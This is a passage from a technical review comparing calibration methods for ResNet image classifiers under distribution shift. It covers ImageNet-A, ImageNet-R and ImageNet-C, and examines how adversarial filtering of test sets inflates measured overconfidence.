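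| Method | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | V2, before | V2, after | Sketch, before | Sketch, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 4.90 | 1.81 | 9.58 | 4.13 | 22.94 | 14.48 |
| Mixup | 2.28 | 1.29 | 6.46 | 4.28 | 18.26 | 15.26 |
| RegMixup | 3.06 | 1.37 | 7.34 | 3.38 | 20.85 | 15.35 |
| AugMix | 4.28 | 2.05 | 3.94 | 3.94 | 21.25 | 14.26 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 3.61 | 1.38 | 7.94 | 4.02 | 19.35 | 17.32 |

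AugMix's figures for ImageNet-V2 are identical with and without scaling. One of them is probably a mistake, because scaling halved AugMix's error on the ordinary photographs, which ImageNet-V2 closely resembles. With that exception, the scaled standard network again did better than every unscaled method.

The sketches are a check on the ImageNet-R results, since both sets consist largely of pictures that are not photographs. Before scaling, the five methods rank in the same order on both sets. After scaling, AugMix is again best, but it beats the standard network by only 0.22 points on sketches, compared with 2.32 on ImageNet-R. Mixup, RegMixup and the ensemble all do worse than the standard network on sketches, the ensemble by almost three points. AugMix's large lead on ImageNet-R therefore does not extend to drawn images in general.

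Pinto and colleagues report that RegMixup had the lowest AdaECE after scaling in 12 of 17 comparisons across all their datasets. Ten of the 12 are on CIFAR images. RegMixup is best on two of the five ImageNet test sets, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2. They conclude that no method is best in every setting.

### SNGP on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R

Fortuin and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on SNGP, tested it as a baseline for their own method, HetSNGP. HetSNGP is meant to handle uncertainty about images far from the training data, as SNGP does, and also uncertainty from unreliable labels, such as those for ImageNet's many dog breeds, which annotators often confuse.

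A network can model unreliable labels by predicting, for each image, how much random noise to add to the logits and how that noise is correlated across classes. It then samples the noisy logits many times and averages the resulting probabilities. HetSNGP adds this noise to SNGP's uncertain logits and draws 5,000 samples per image. Fortuin and colleagues also tested the label-noise part alone, in an otherwise standard network.

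They trained ten networks with each method. The table gives the averages, with accuracy and ECE in per cent.

| Method | Ordinary ECE | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-R NLL | ImageNet-R ECE | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-A NLL | ImageNet-A ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 3.3 | 22.9 | 5.907 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 8.098 | 42.1 |
| Label noise only | 3.3 | 23.5 | 5.761 | 25.1 | 1.0 | 7.941 | 43.6 |
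| SNGP | 1.4 | 23.0 | 5.344 | 17.5 | 0.7 | 7.184 | 35.6 |
| HetSNGP | 3.3 | 23.2 | 5.452 | 22.5 | 1.6 | 7.113 | 40.1 |

SNGP reduced ECE by 6.4 percentage points on ImageNet-R and 6.5 on ImageNet-A. The standard errors are at most 0.1 points, so chance can't explain these reductions. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 points on each set, so the improvement in ECE comes almost entirely from lower confidence. If the networks were overconfident in every bin, SNGP lowered average confidence from 46.8% to 40.5% on ImageNet-R and from 42.7% to 36.3% on ImageNet-A.

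The NLL also improved. On ImageNet-A it fell by 0.914, so the geometric mean probability of the correct class was about 2.5 times as high as with the standard network. On ImageNet-R, that probability was about 1.8 times as high. Even so, all four methods had a higher NLL on ImageNet-A than the 6.91 that equal probabilities for all 1,000 classes would give. On ImageNet-R, all four were well below that value.

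HetSNGP has the highest accuracy and lowest NLL on ImageNet-A, but its ECE there is 4.5 points worse than SNGP's. Modelling label noise raised ECE on both datasets, with or without SNGP.

Fortuin and colleagues tested MIMO on ImageNet-A but did not report a deep ensemble. MIMO is a related method that trains several subnetworks inside one network, which takes less compute. Its ECE was 43.2%, slightly worse than the standard network's 42.1%, although its accuracy was higher at 1.3% and its NLL lower at 7.777. The ECE result agrees with the unscaled results of Pinto and colleagues, in which an ensemble hardly improved calibration on ImageNet-A.

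SNGP adds little to prediction time with a network of this size. It took 0.047 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.040 for a standard ResNet-50.

In another experiment, Fortuin and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with 21,843 classes. (A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and uses attention to relate them to one another.) SNGP raised the transformer's accuracy from 14.9% to 16.5% on ImageNet-A and from 31.1% to 32.8% on ImageNet-R. HetSNGP reached 17.2% and 33.6%. Fortuin and colleagues left out spectral normalisation, which they found unnecessary for this architecture. They also predicted from the trained output weights alone, ignoring the weights' variance, because using it made the network underfit. The part of SNGP that lowers confidence therefore played no role in these accuracy gains.

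### 1,000 classes or 200

Pinto and colleagues' standard network classified 36.4% of ImageNet-R images correctly, while Fortuin and colleagues' classified only 22.9%. The two networks are almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, at 76.6% and 75.9%. Small differences in training are unlikely to produce a gap of 13.5 points on one test set and only 0.7 on another.

A difference in scoring would explain the gap. Scoring on 200 classes can only raise accuracy, and Hendrycks and colleagues got 36.1% that way with a standard ResNet-50, almost the same as Pinto and colleagues' result. The page of timm results also suggests 200-class scoring, since it pairs each network's results on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R with its accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. That is weak evidence, because a network trained with timm doesn't have to be scored the same way.

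The figures of Fortuin and colleagues are consistent with scoring over all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used Google Research's *Robustness Metrics*, a library that loads its test images through TensorFlow's collection of datasets. According to TensorFlow, that collection labels ImageNet-R images from 0 to 999, as ImageNet does, so a program can compare the labels directly with the output of a 1,000-class network. This doesn't settle the matter, because a program could still discard logits after loading the images. But Fortuin and colleagues also say that they restricted their 21,843-class transformer to ImageNet's 1,000 classes before testing it on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, among other sets.

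*Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* provides more support. Its standard ResNet-50 reached 22.31% accuracy on ImageNet-R and 0.71% on ImageNet-A, close to the results of Fortuin and colleagues. Its RegMixup model reached 25.70% and 2.27%, compared with 39.76% and 5.96% in the study by RegMixup's developers. With the same method and architecture, accuracy on ImageNet-R was thus 14 points lower, about the same difference as for the standard network.

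The calibration results also suggest that Pinto and colleagues spread the probability over 200 classes instead of 1,000, which one would expect to raise confidence. ImageNet-V2 contains all 1,000 classes, so the two kinds of scoring are identical there, and the standard networks of the two studies have similar calibration errors, 9.58% for Pinto and colleagues and 7.7% for Fortuin and colleagues. On ImageNet-A the errors are 52.30% and 42.1%. On ImageNet-R, adding accuracy to calibration error gives an average confidence of about 57% for Pinto and colleagues and 47% for Fortuin and colleagues. Confidence is thus about ten points higher for Pinto and colleagues on both 200-class sets.

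The evidence is indirect but consistent, and 200-class scoring is by far the most likely explanation. A merged table would therefore be misleading, and only differences within one study are informative. For example, Fortuin and colleagues' standard network, which nobody had done anything to improve, has an ECE of 42.1% on ImageNet-A. In a merged table, it would rank above four of Pinto and colleagues' five temperature-scaled methods, including the ensemble and AugMix.

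### SNGP's improvement next to that of a temperature

Fortuin and colleagues compared SNGP with a standard network that had no temperature scaling. Because SNGP's kernel amplitude acts much like a temperature, temperature scaling might give any network part of the same advantage. None of these studies applied temperature scaling to both SNGP and a standard network on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R, but the table shows SNGP's improvement beside the effect of scaling in the study by Pinto and colleagues. Calibration error is in per cent, measured as ECE by Fortuin and colleagues and as AdaECE by Pinto and colleagues.

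| Test set | Standard network to SNGP (Fortuin and colleagues) | Reduction (points) | Standard network to the same network with $T = 1.19$ (Pinto and colleagues) | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 3.3 to 1.4 | 1.9 | 4.90 to 1.81 | 3.1 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 7.7 to 4.1 | 3.6 | 9.58 to 4.13 | 5.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 23.9 to 17.5 | 6.4 | 20.48 to 13.56 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 42.1 to 35.6 | 6.5 | 52.30 to 44.90 | 7.4 |

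On all four sets, dividing every logit by a single constant achieved at least as large a reduction as SNGP. The comparison is rough, because the networks started from different levels of overconfidence and the scoring probably differed on the last two sets. But it shows that SNGP's 6.5-point reduction on ImageNet-A is not evidence that it recognises unfamiliar images, since uniform scaling could have produced the same reduction.

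There are some signs that SNGP does more than this. It reduced ECE somewhat more on the shifted sets than the temperature did, relative to the reduction each achieved on ordinary ImageNet. SNGP's reduction was 3.4 times as large on ImageNet-A as on ordinary ImageNet, compared with 2.4 times for the temperature. Distance awareness should produce such a pattern, but ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If SNGP became slightly underconfident on ordinary photographs, it lowered confidence there by more than the 1.9-point drop in ECE, and the pattern could disappear when measured by the change in confidence.

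A comparison in the study by Fortuin and colleagues avoids part of this problem. The label-noise network and HetSNGP both have an ECE of 3.3% on ordinary photographs, and they differ mainly in that HetSNGP includes SNGP. Adding SNGP reduced ECE from 25.1% to 22.5% on ImageNet-R and from 43.6% to 40.1% on ImageNet-A. If both networks were equally overconfident on ordinary photographs, these reductions of 2.6 and 3.5 points estimate how much distance awareness contributes beyond the general level of confidence. They are about half of SNGP's improvement over the standard network. The estimate is approximate because the two networks may also differ in other settings, such as the softmax temperature.

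Pinto and colleagues applied temperature scaling to both the standard network and SNGP in their CIFAR experiments. SNGP kept an advantage on ordinary images, lowering the wide ResNet's AdaECE after scaling from 1.34% to 0.87% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.84% to 1.94% on CIFAR-100. Results were mixed on two later collections of natural images for the CIFAR-10 classes. After scaling, SNGP was slightly worse than the standard network on CIFAR-10.1 (4.36% compared with 4.13%) and slightly better on CIFAR-10.2 (8.33% compared with 8.81%). These shifts are much milder than those in ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R, but the results provide no evidence that SNGP's advantage grows when images differ from the training set.

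### A second test of Mixup and RegMixup

*Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* repeats part of the comparison by Pinto and colleagues, with a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16. It omits AugMix, SNGP and ensembles but covers several Mixup variants, including RankMixup and MIT-A, a version of Wang and colleagues' method for recovering unmixed logits. SK Mixup (short for "similarity kernel") is the paper's own method, and SK RegMixup combines it with RegMixup. The table gives ECE in per cent, before temperature scaling.

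| Training | ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R, ViT-S/16 | ImageNet-A, ViT-S/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 24.77 | 43.00 | 35.93 | 45.03 |
| Mixup | 19.20 | 37.92 | 29.29 | 41.07 |
| RegMixup | 22.67 | 40.14 | 32.64 | 44.40 |
| RankMixup | 24.81 | 43.81 | 37.37 | 46.82 |
| MIT-A | 17.83 | 37.37 | 31.07 | 41.80 |
| SK Mixup | 19.88 | 36.93 | 28.56 | 39.33 |
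| SK RegMixup | 18.44 | 34.93 | 26.23 | 38.25 |

Mixup reduced the calibration error of an uncorrected ResNet-50 by almost the same amount in both studies. The reduction was 5.6 percentage points on ImageNet-R and 5.1 on ImageNet-A here, compared with 5.8 and 4.9 for Pinto and colleagues. This agreement is surprising because the two groups probably scored their networks on different numbers of classes.

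RegMixup's benefit varies more between the studies. On ImageNet-A it reduced the error by 2.9 points here, less than half of the 6.7 that its developers measured, and Mixup did better than RegMixup with both architectures. Scoring over 1,000 classes lowers accuracy, which may explain some of the difference. RegMixup therefore ranks first on ImageNet-A before scaling in only one of the two studies, while Mixup outperforms RegMixup on ImageNet-R in both.

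Better calibration on ordinary ImageNet doesn't ensure better calibration on shifted data. RankMixup cut the ResNet-50's ECE on ordinary ImageNet from 4.12% to 2.07%, lower than RegMixup's 2.61%, but its calibration on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R was slightly worse than the standard network's.

SK Mixup blends similar pictures strongly and dissimilar ones weakly. The reasoning is that a blend of two very different pictures is less likely to resemble either class, so its label is more likely to be wrong. For each pair, the method replaces Mixup's fixed $\alpha$ with

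$$\tau = \tau_{\max}\exp\left(-\frac{\bar d - 1}{2\tau_{\text{std}}^2}\right)$$

where $\bar d$ is the squared distance between the features of the two pictures, divided by the average for the batch. With the default values $\tau_{\max} = 1$ and $\tau_{\text{std}} = 0.25$, a pair at half the average squared distance gets $\tau = 55$, which makes nearly every blend close to half and half. A pair at one and a half times the average gets $\tau = 0.018$, so the blend is almost always one picture or the other. Combined with RegMixup, this gave the lowest ECE in three of the four columns and also the highest accuracy on both sets with both architectures.

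The paper's results after temperature scaling, which come from smaller images and a ResNet-101, are another example of scaling reversing a ranking. On Tiny-ImageNet, RegMixup had an ECE of 10.19% before scaling, much worse than the standard network's 4.03%. After scaling, RegMixup had 0.84% and the standard network 1.62%. On the CIFAR sets, RegMixup was better than the standard network before scaling but worse after it, with 1.27% compared with 0.58% on CIFAR-10 and 2.66% compared with 1.82% on CIFAR-100. Pinto and colleagues had found RegMixup better on both CIFAR sets even after scaling, with a wide ResNet and a ResNet-50.

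## What calibration error shows when almost every answer is wrong

On ImageNet-A, a standard ResNet-50 gets about 97% of images wrong, and every method that Pinto and colleagues tested has a calibration error above 40%, even after temperature scaling. With so few right answers, the calibration error is close to the network's average confidence. A method can reduce the error by making the network more accurate or less confident, and the published figures are enough to roughly separate these two effects.

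### Splitting calibration error into confidence and accuracy

Suppose a network is overconfident in every bin, so that $\text{conf}(B_m) \ge \text{acc}(B_m)$ for all $m$. The absolute values in the ECE formula then make no difference, and the weighted bins add up to averages over the whole test set:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

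Average confidence therefore equals accuracy plus ECE, or accuracy plus AdaECE. These values are calculated, not published measurements, and they depend on the condition about the bins.

If the network is underconfident in some bins, its average confidence is lower than this sum. The difference is at most twice the accuracy, or 5.5 percentage points for a network that gets 2.76% right, and it approaches that limit only if nearly all the right answers have confidence near zero. The results of Pinto and colleagues suggest a much smaller difference, because their ECE and AdaECE on ImageNet-A nearly agree.

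The table applies the calculation to their temperature-scaled networks on ImageNet-A. The last two columns split each method's advantage over the standard network into a part from higher accuracy and a part from lower confidence, in percentage points.

| Method | AdaECE (%) | Accuracy (%) | Implied average confidence (%) | From accuracy | From confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 44.90 | 2.76 | 47.7 | | |
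| Mixup | 44.63 | 3.29 | 47.9 | 0.53 | −0.26 |
| RegMixup | 41.18 | 5.96 | 47.1 | 3.20 | 0.52 |
| AugMix | 42.83 | 2.63 | 45.5 | −0.13 | 2.20 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 42.88 | 2.11 | 45.0 | −0.65 | 2.67 |

RegMixup has the lowest calibration error, but 86% of its advantage over the standard network comes from classifying more images correctly. It is almost as confident as the standard network. Lower confidence accounted for 3.45 points of its advantage before temperature scaling, which removed most of that contribution. AugMix and the ensemble are less accurate than the standard network, so their lower calibration errors come only from lower confidence. The ensemble's figure is doubtful because temperature scaling reduced its calibration error far more on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-R.

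In the results of Fortuin and colleagues, SNGP reduced ECE by 6.5 points, 6.4 of which came from lower confidence. HetSNGP, which adds a model of label noise, reduced ECE by 2.0 points, half from higher accuracy and half from lower confidence. MIMO, a network containing several subnetworks, raised accuracy by 0.7 points but confidence by 1.8 points, so its calibration got worse.

The accuracy part can vary a lot between studies. When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ImageNet-A, they measured 6.6% accuracy for a ResNet-50 trained with Mixup and 3.8% with AugMix, compared with 2.17% for their standard network. Mixup's gain of 4.4 points is larger than any method's advantage in AdaECE in the table. A different training procedure could therefore change the ranking on ImageNet-A even if the networks' confidence stayed the same.

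### How filtering makes a calibrated classifier look overconfident

An image's place in ImageNet-A depends on two ResNet-50s having misclassified it. This kind of selection creates overconfidence even in a perfect forecaster. Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 1,000 answers with confidence 0.6 and another 1,000 with confidence 0.9. It makes 400 errors in the first group and 100 in the second. If a researcher keeps only the errors, the result is:

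| Answers | Number | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Errors only | 500 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.66 |

The classifier has not changed, but its ECE has risen from zero to 0.66. In general, the average confidence of a calibrated classifier on its own errors is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat p\,(1-\hat p)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-\hat p]}$$

where $\hat p$ is its confidence and the averages run over the unfiltered images. Consider a calibrated classifier with the same 76.6% accuracy as the standard ResNet-50, which gives confidence 0.95 to 60% of images and 0.49 to the rest. Its average confidence on its errors is 0.55. That is higher than the 47.7% calculated for the standard network on ImageNet-A, so a calibration error of 44.90% does not by itself prove that the network handles difficult photographs badly.

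Forecasters face the same problem. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) concludes that judging forecasts only on cases where something extreme happened can discredit even the most skilful ones. Selecting cases by the forecast does not cause this problem. In the example, if we kept only the answers with confidence 0.9, 90% of them would still be right. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by prediction and averaging the outcomes in each group. ECE already does this, but no choice of bins can correct for a filter that has removed the right answers.

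Such selection also gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate the chance of disaster, if they know that only disasters will count. The equivalent on ImageNet-A is to lower confidence on every image. A network that kept its predictions but always reported 3% confidence would have an almost perfect ECE there, but its confidence would not help a user decide which answers to trust.

Filtering affects a network that took no part in it only to the extent that the network shares the filter's errors. Suppose a second calibrated network gives the same confidences to the same 2,000 images, but at each level of confidence its errors are independent of the first network's. Of the 500 images that remain, it correctly classifies 60% of the 400 with 60% confidence and 90% of the 100 with 90% confidence, or 330 images. Its accuracy is therefore 66%, which equals its average confidence, so its ECE stays at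 zero. If it shared 95% of the first network's errors, its accuracy would be 5% and its ECE 0.61. A newly trained ResNet-50 gets only 2% to 3% of ImageNet-A right, so it shares nearly all of the filter's errors.

ImageNet-A differs from ordinary photographs both because it was filtered and because its candidate images came from other websites. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the sets by Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two collections of images are in the features of a pretrained network. The distance from ImageNet's validation images is 0.99 for its test images and 50.40 for ImageNet-A. This confirms a large shift, but the filter probably increased the distance, so the figure cannot separate the effect of filtering from that of the new sources.

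### Ambiguous and wrong labels

Selecting images that a network misclassifies produces a pure covariate shift only if every image has one certain label. Suppose 60% of people would label a blurred animal "fox" and 40% "dog", and a network gives exactly these probabilities. The network predicts "fox", so a filter that keeps only errors will keep such a picture only if its official label is "dog". Filtering therefore raises $p(\text{dog} \mid x)$ from 0.4 to 1, whereas covariate shift requires $p(y \mid x)$ to stay fixed. No network could have predicted this change from the picture.

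There is evidence of this effect in language tasks. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues filtered four English-language test sets with 18 models. For each model, they trained many weak classifiers on its features and removed the examples that most of these classifiers got right. Two of the test sets had labels from five people per example, and these people agreed less about the remaining examples when the filtering model was stronger. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

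The effect is probably weaker in ImageNet-A. The 15% limit on the probability of the correct class would have excluded the blurred animal, because the network gave "dog" a probability of 40%. The researchers also avoided overlapping classes and selected clear photographs by hand.

Wrong labels are a more serious concern. Estimates of their share in ImageNet-A range from about 6% to 10%, which is higher than the 2.76% accuracy of a standard ResNet-50. If 6% of the labels were wrong and the network named the real object in half of those images, its true accuracy would be 5.8%. Its calibration error would fall by three points, more than the advantage of AugMix or the ensemble. However, correcting the labels would help all the methods, so the differences between them might change much less.

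### Why five ResNet-50s can do worse than one

In the study by Pinto and colleagues, the ensemble has the highest accuracy on ordinary photographs, 78.22% compared with 76.60% for a single standard network, but the lowest on ImageNet-A, 2.11% compared with 2.76%. The filter may plausibly explain this. A new ResNet-50 can classify an ImageNet-A photograph correctly only where it differs from the two networks that misclassified it during filtering. Averaging five networks removes many of their individual differences and brings the prediction closer to a typical ResNet-50's answer, which is usually wrong on these images.

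If five networks were each right on 2.76% of the images, independently of one another, a majority of them would be right on only 0.02%. If all five were right on the same images, the ensemble would also be right on 2.76%. The ensemble averages predictions, so one very confident network can outweigh several less confident ones. Still, its actual accuracy of 2.11% is much closer to the second case, which suggests that the networks mostly succeed on the same images and that averaging loses some of the correct answers they don't share.

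Phang and colleagues found a similar handicap when they tested each language model on examples filtered with that same pretrained model. All fell several places in the ranking except the weakest, which were already at the bottom and did not rise. The researchers also tested models on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool certain models. In the two rounds aimed at RoBERTa-large, most models scored at about chance, but RoBERTa-large scored markedly below it.

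Image classifiers show weaker signs of this. VGG-16 and VGG-19 with batch normalisation are older networks that do worse than a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, but on ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues measured their accuracy at 2.63% and 2.95%, compared with 2.17% for a newly trained ResNet-50. However, DenseNet-121, which was also not used in the filtering, scored only 2.16%, and the deeper ResNet-152 reached 6.05%, so any handicap for the ResNet family is small.

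The explanation for the ensemble is uncertain. MIMO, which also combines several predictions, was more accurate than a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, although its subnetworks share most of their weights. The 0.65-point loss is also about as large as the difference between the standard networks of Pinto and colleagues (2.76%) and Hendrycks and colleagues (2.17%), which differ only in how they were trained and tested.

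The filter also exaggerates differences in accuracy just above the level of a ResNet-50. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet models and found that models below that level scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, or 0.5% with 200 classes. Above it, each additional percentage point on ordinary photographs of the same classes came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. RegMixup improved accuracy on ordinary ImageNet by 1.08 points, so at least part of its 3.20-point gain on ImageNet-A may reflect this general trend rather than special robustness to unusual photographs. The ensemble improved more on ordinary photographs, by 1.62 points, but did not follow the trend.

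### The case for filtered test sets

Hendrycks and colleagues used the filter to remove images with easy background cues. They defend it by pointing out that every type of network they tested did badly, not just ResNet-50. This included vision transformers, the best of which, DeiT-base, got 28.2% right. A ResNet-50 also could not learn a simple trick from the dataset, since it still got less than 2% of the remaining images right after further training on 80% of ImageNet-A.

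Phang and colleagues found that filtering test sets with stronger models generally made them harder for all models, not only for the one used to filter. They consider this a viable way to build harder tests, but recommend evaluating a wide range of models and not using the filtering model to measure difficulty. The main comparisons of uncertainty methods on ImageNet-A largely go against this advice, since they use only ResNet-50s.

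Taori and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing that filtering can produce a test that is hard only for the models of its time. Their example is SWAG, a filtered language test of everyday reasoning. The best model scored 59% when the test came out, and two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%, about the same as a human expert. ImageNet-A stayed hard for longer, but the leading pretrained models now score around 90%.

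A test set of images that a network gets wrong is useful for uncertainty estimation because it shows how confident the network is in its errors, which matters to anyone deciding whether to check an answer. An average confidence of 47.7% on such images is a weakness if users rely on low confidence to warn them of errors. That figure does not measure calibration on difficult photographs in general.

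### Sampling error with 7,500 images

A standard network's 2.76% accuracy on ImageNet-A amounts to 207 right answers. If the images are a random sample from a larger pool of similar photographs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0276 \times 0.9724}{7500}} = 0.0019,$$

or 0.19 percentage points. The ensemble got about 158 images right, 49 fewer. Even if the two methods had no right answers in common, this difference would be about 2.6 standard errors, so the choice of images alone is an unlikely explanation.

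The sampling error in AdaECE depends on how widely the confidences vary, which the study does not report. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard error would be about 0.4 points for one method and 0.5 for the difference between two. The uncertainty in a difference is probably smaller, because all methods are tested on the same images and tend to do worse on the same ones. By this estimate, the advantages of RegMixup, AugMix and the ensemble are too large to be sampling noise, but Mixup's 0.27-point advantage could easily be.

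Training more networks does not reduce the error that comes from using a limited set of test images, since Fortuin and colleagues tested all ten networks trained with each method on the same 7,500 photographs. SNGP's 0.1-point gain in accuracy corresponds to about seven images and is too small to interpret.

### Why ImageNet-R is more informative

People chose the images in ImageNet-R without checking whether a classifier got them wrong, so the selection does not create overconfidence in the same way. A standard network gets about 10,900 of the 30,000 images right, an average of about 730 in each of 15 bins, compared with 14 on ImageNet-A. Being too cautious also raises ECE on ImageNet-R. A network that always reported 3% confidence would have an ECE of about 33%, compared with the standard network's 13.5%.

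We can calculate the same split for ImageNet-R after temperature scaling. The condition about the bins is less certain to hold here, because accuracy may exceed confidence among low-confidence answers, but ECE and AdaECE are again almost equal.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Implied average confidence (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 36.41 | 50.0 | | |
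| Mixup | 39.05 | 51.1 | +2.64 | +1.16 |
| RegMixup | 39.76 | 53.1 | +3.35 | +3.09 |
| AugMix | 38.29 | 49.5 | +1.88 | −0.44 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 38.94 | 52.5 | +2.53 | +2.52 |

RegMixup and the ensemble are more accurate than the standard network but also more confident by almost as much, so they are about as overconfident as it is. AugMix is the only method with both higher accuracy and lower confidence. It is less overconfident mostly because of its higher accuracy on ImageNet-R and entirely because of its lower confidence on ImageNet-A.

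The two datasets also differ much more in accuracy than in confidence. The standard network's average confidence is 50.0% on ImageNet-R and 47.7% on ImageNet-A, a difference of 2.3 points, while its accuracy differs by 33.7 points. Similarly, in Fortuin and colleagues' results, average confidence is 4.1 points lower on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-R for the standard network and 4.2 points lower for SNGP. SNGP therefore lowered confidence relative to the standard network by almost the same amount on both datasets, although the networks are right on nearly a quarter of the images in ImageNet-R and fewer than 1% in ImageNet-A.

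## Whether results on corrupted images carry over to natural shifts

Only part of the four methods' success on corrupted images carries over to natural images, and their results on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are often much worse. On corrupted images, SNGP and deep ensembles cut a ResNet-50's calibration error by more than half. Most tests of the methods under covariate shift use corrupted images because researchers can generate them at any severity without collecting or labelling new ones.

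### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C in 2019. They applied 15 corruptions to the test images of ImageNet and CIFAR-10: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every test image has 75 corrupted versions.

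ImageNet-C contains the same pictures with the same labels at every severity, so any change in accuracy or confidence comes from the corruption. No network was used to select the images, which avoids the problems of ImageNet-A's filter. The corrupted images are still hard to classify, and Hendrycks and colleagues note in the AugMix paper that the error of modern networks rises from 22% on ordinary ImageNet images to 64% on ImageNet-C.

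However, the corruptions change only low-level properties such as colour, sharpness and texture. A blurred photograph of a lighthouse still shows the same lighthouse from the same angle, whereas ImageNet-R contains cartoons of lighthouses.

### Ensembles and temperature scaling in the first large benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues set the pattern for later studies. They trained 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s on ImageNet, then tested them on 16 corruptions at five intensities, giving 80 corrupted versions of each test set. They compared a standard network, temperature scaling, an ensemble of ten networks and several approximations to Bayesian neural networks. One of these, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random units during prediction and averages the predictions from many passes.

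The table gives the ECE in per cent. A quarter of the 80 corrupted sets had a higher ECE than the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

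The ensemble degraded least as the corruptions became stronger. Its extra capacity does not explain this, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. Most of the benefit came from the first five members.

Good calibration on ordinary images usually did not carry over to corrupted ones. Temperature scaling worked well under mild corruption and even beat the ensemble there on CIFAR-10 (lower-quartile ECE of 2.2% versus 3.1%), but its ECE rose steeply as corruption increased.

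The ranking of methods also depended on the data. On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, a Bayesian method that did not scale well to ImageNet performed best. When Ovadia and colleagues randomly reassigned some of the input categories in online advertising data, the ensemble's median ECE was 10.0%, slightly worse than the standard network's 9.7%, and temperature scaling raised it to 11.3%.

The ensemble's lead over a temperature-scaled network did not reappear on ImageNet-R, where the unscaled ensemble of Pinto and colleagues had a higher calibration error than their scaled standard network. The change to natural images may not be the reason, because their unscaled ensemble also did worse (13.52%) than their scaled standard network (12.62%) on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, both using wide ResNets. Part of the disagreement is therefore between the two studies rather than between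 corrupted and natural images. The studies used different networks and ensembles of different sizes.

### SNGP on ImageNet-C

Ovadia and colleagues also tried Gaussian processes, but found them hard to train with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. SNGP solved that problem. Liu and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-C with ResNet-50s. The table gives their averages over ten random seeds.

| Method | ECE (%) | Accuracy (%) | NLL |
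|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 10.3 | 40.5 | 3.21 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 7.4 | 40.6 | 3.14 |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 4.9 | 41.3 | 3.06 |
| SNGP (both) | 4.5 | 41.1 | 3.03 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.6 | 42.4 | 2.96 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 4.7 | 44.9 | 2.82 |

By ECE, SNGP matches the ensemble with a single network. By NLL, the ensemble is clearly better, mainly because it classifies more images correctly.

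As on ordinary images, spectral normalisation adds little once the Gaussian-process layer is in place. SNGP and the layer alone differ by 0.4 points, much less than the 1.2-point margin that Liu and colleagues give for SNGP's ECE. The difference is also small on the corrupted CIFAR sets, where SNGP and the layer alone have ECEs of 9.9% and 10.0% respectively on CIFAR-10-C, and 6.0% and 5.9% on CIFAR-100-C.

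Splitting each reduction in calibration error into higher accuracy and lower confidence, as for ImageNet-A, makes it clearer how much of this carries over. The table shows both parts in percentage points, without temperature scaling. The ImageNet-C figures come from Liu and colleagues. For ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the ensemble's figures come from Pinto and colleagues and SNGP's from Fortuin and colleagues.

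| Test set | Ensemble, from accuracy | Ensemble, from confidence | SNGP, from accuracy | SNGP, from confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 4.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6.3 |
| ImageNet-A | −0.7 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 6.4 |

The split is rough, especially for ImageNet-C, where a network may be underconfident on some corruptions. Even so, the two methods differ sharply. The ensemble improves calibration on ImageNet-C mostly by classifying more images correctly. Its accuracy gain is smaller on ImageNet-R and becomes a loss on ImageNet-A, so most of the calibration improvement disappears.

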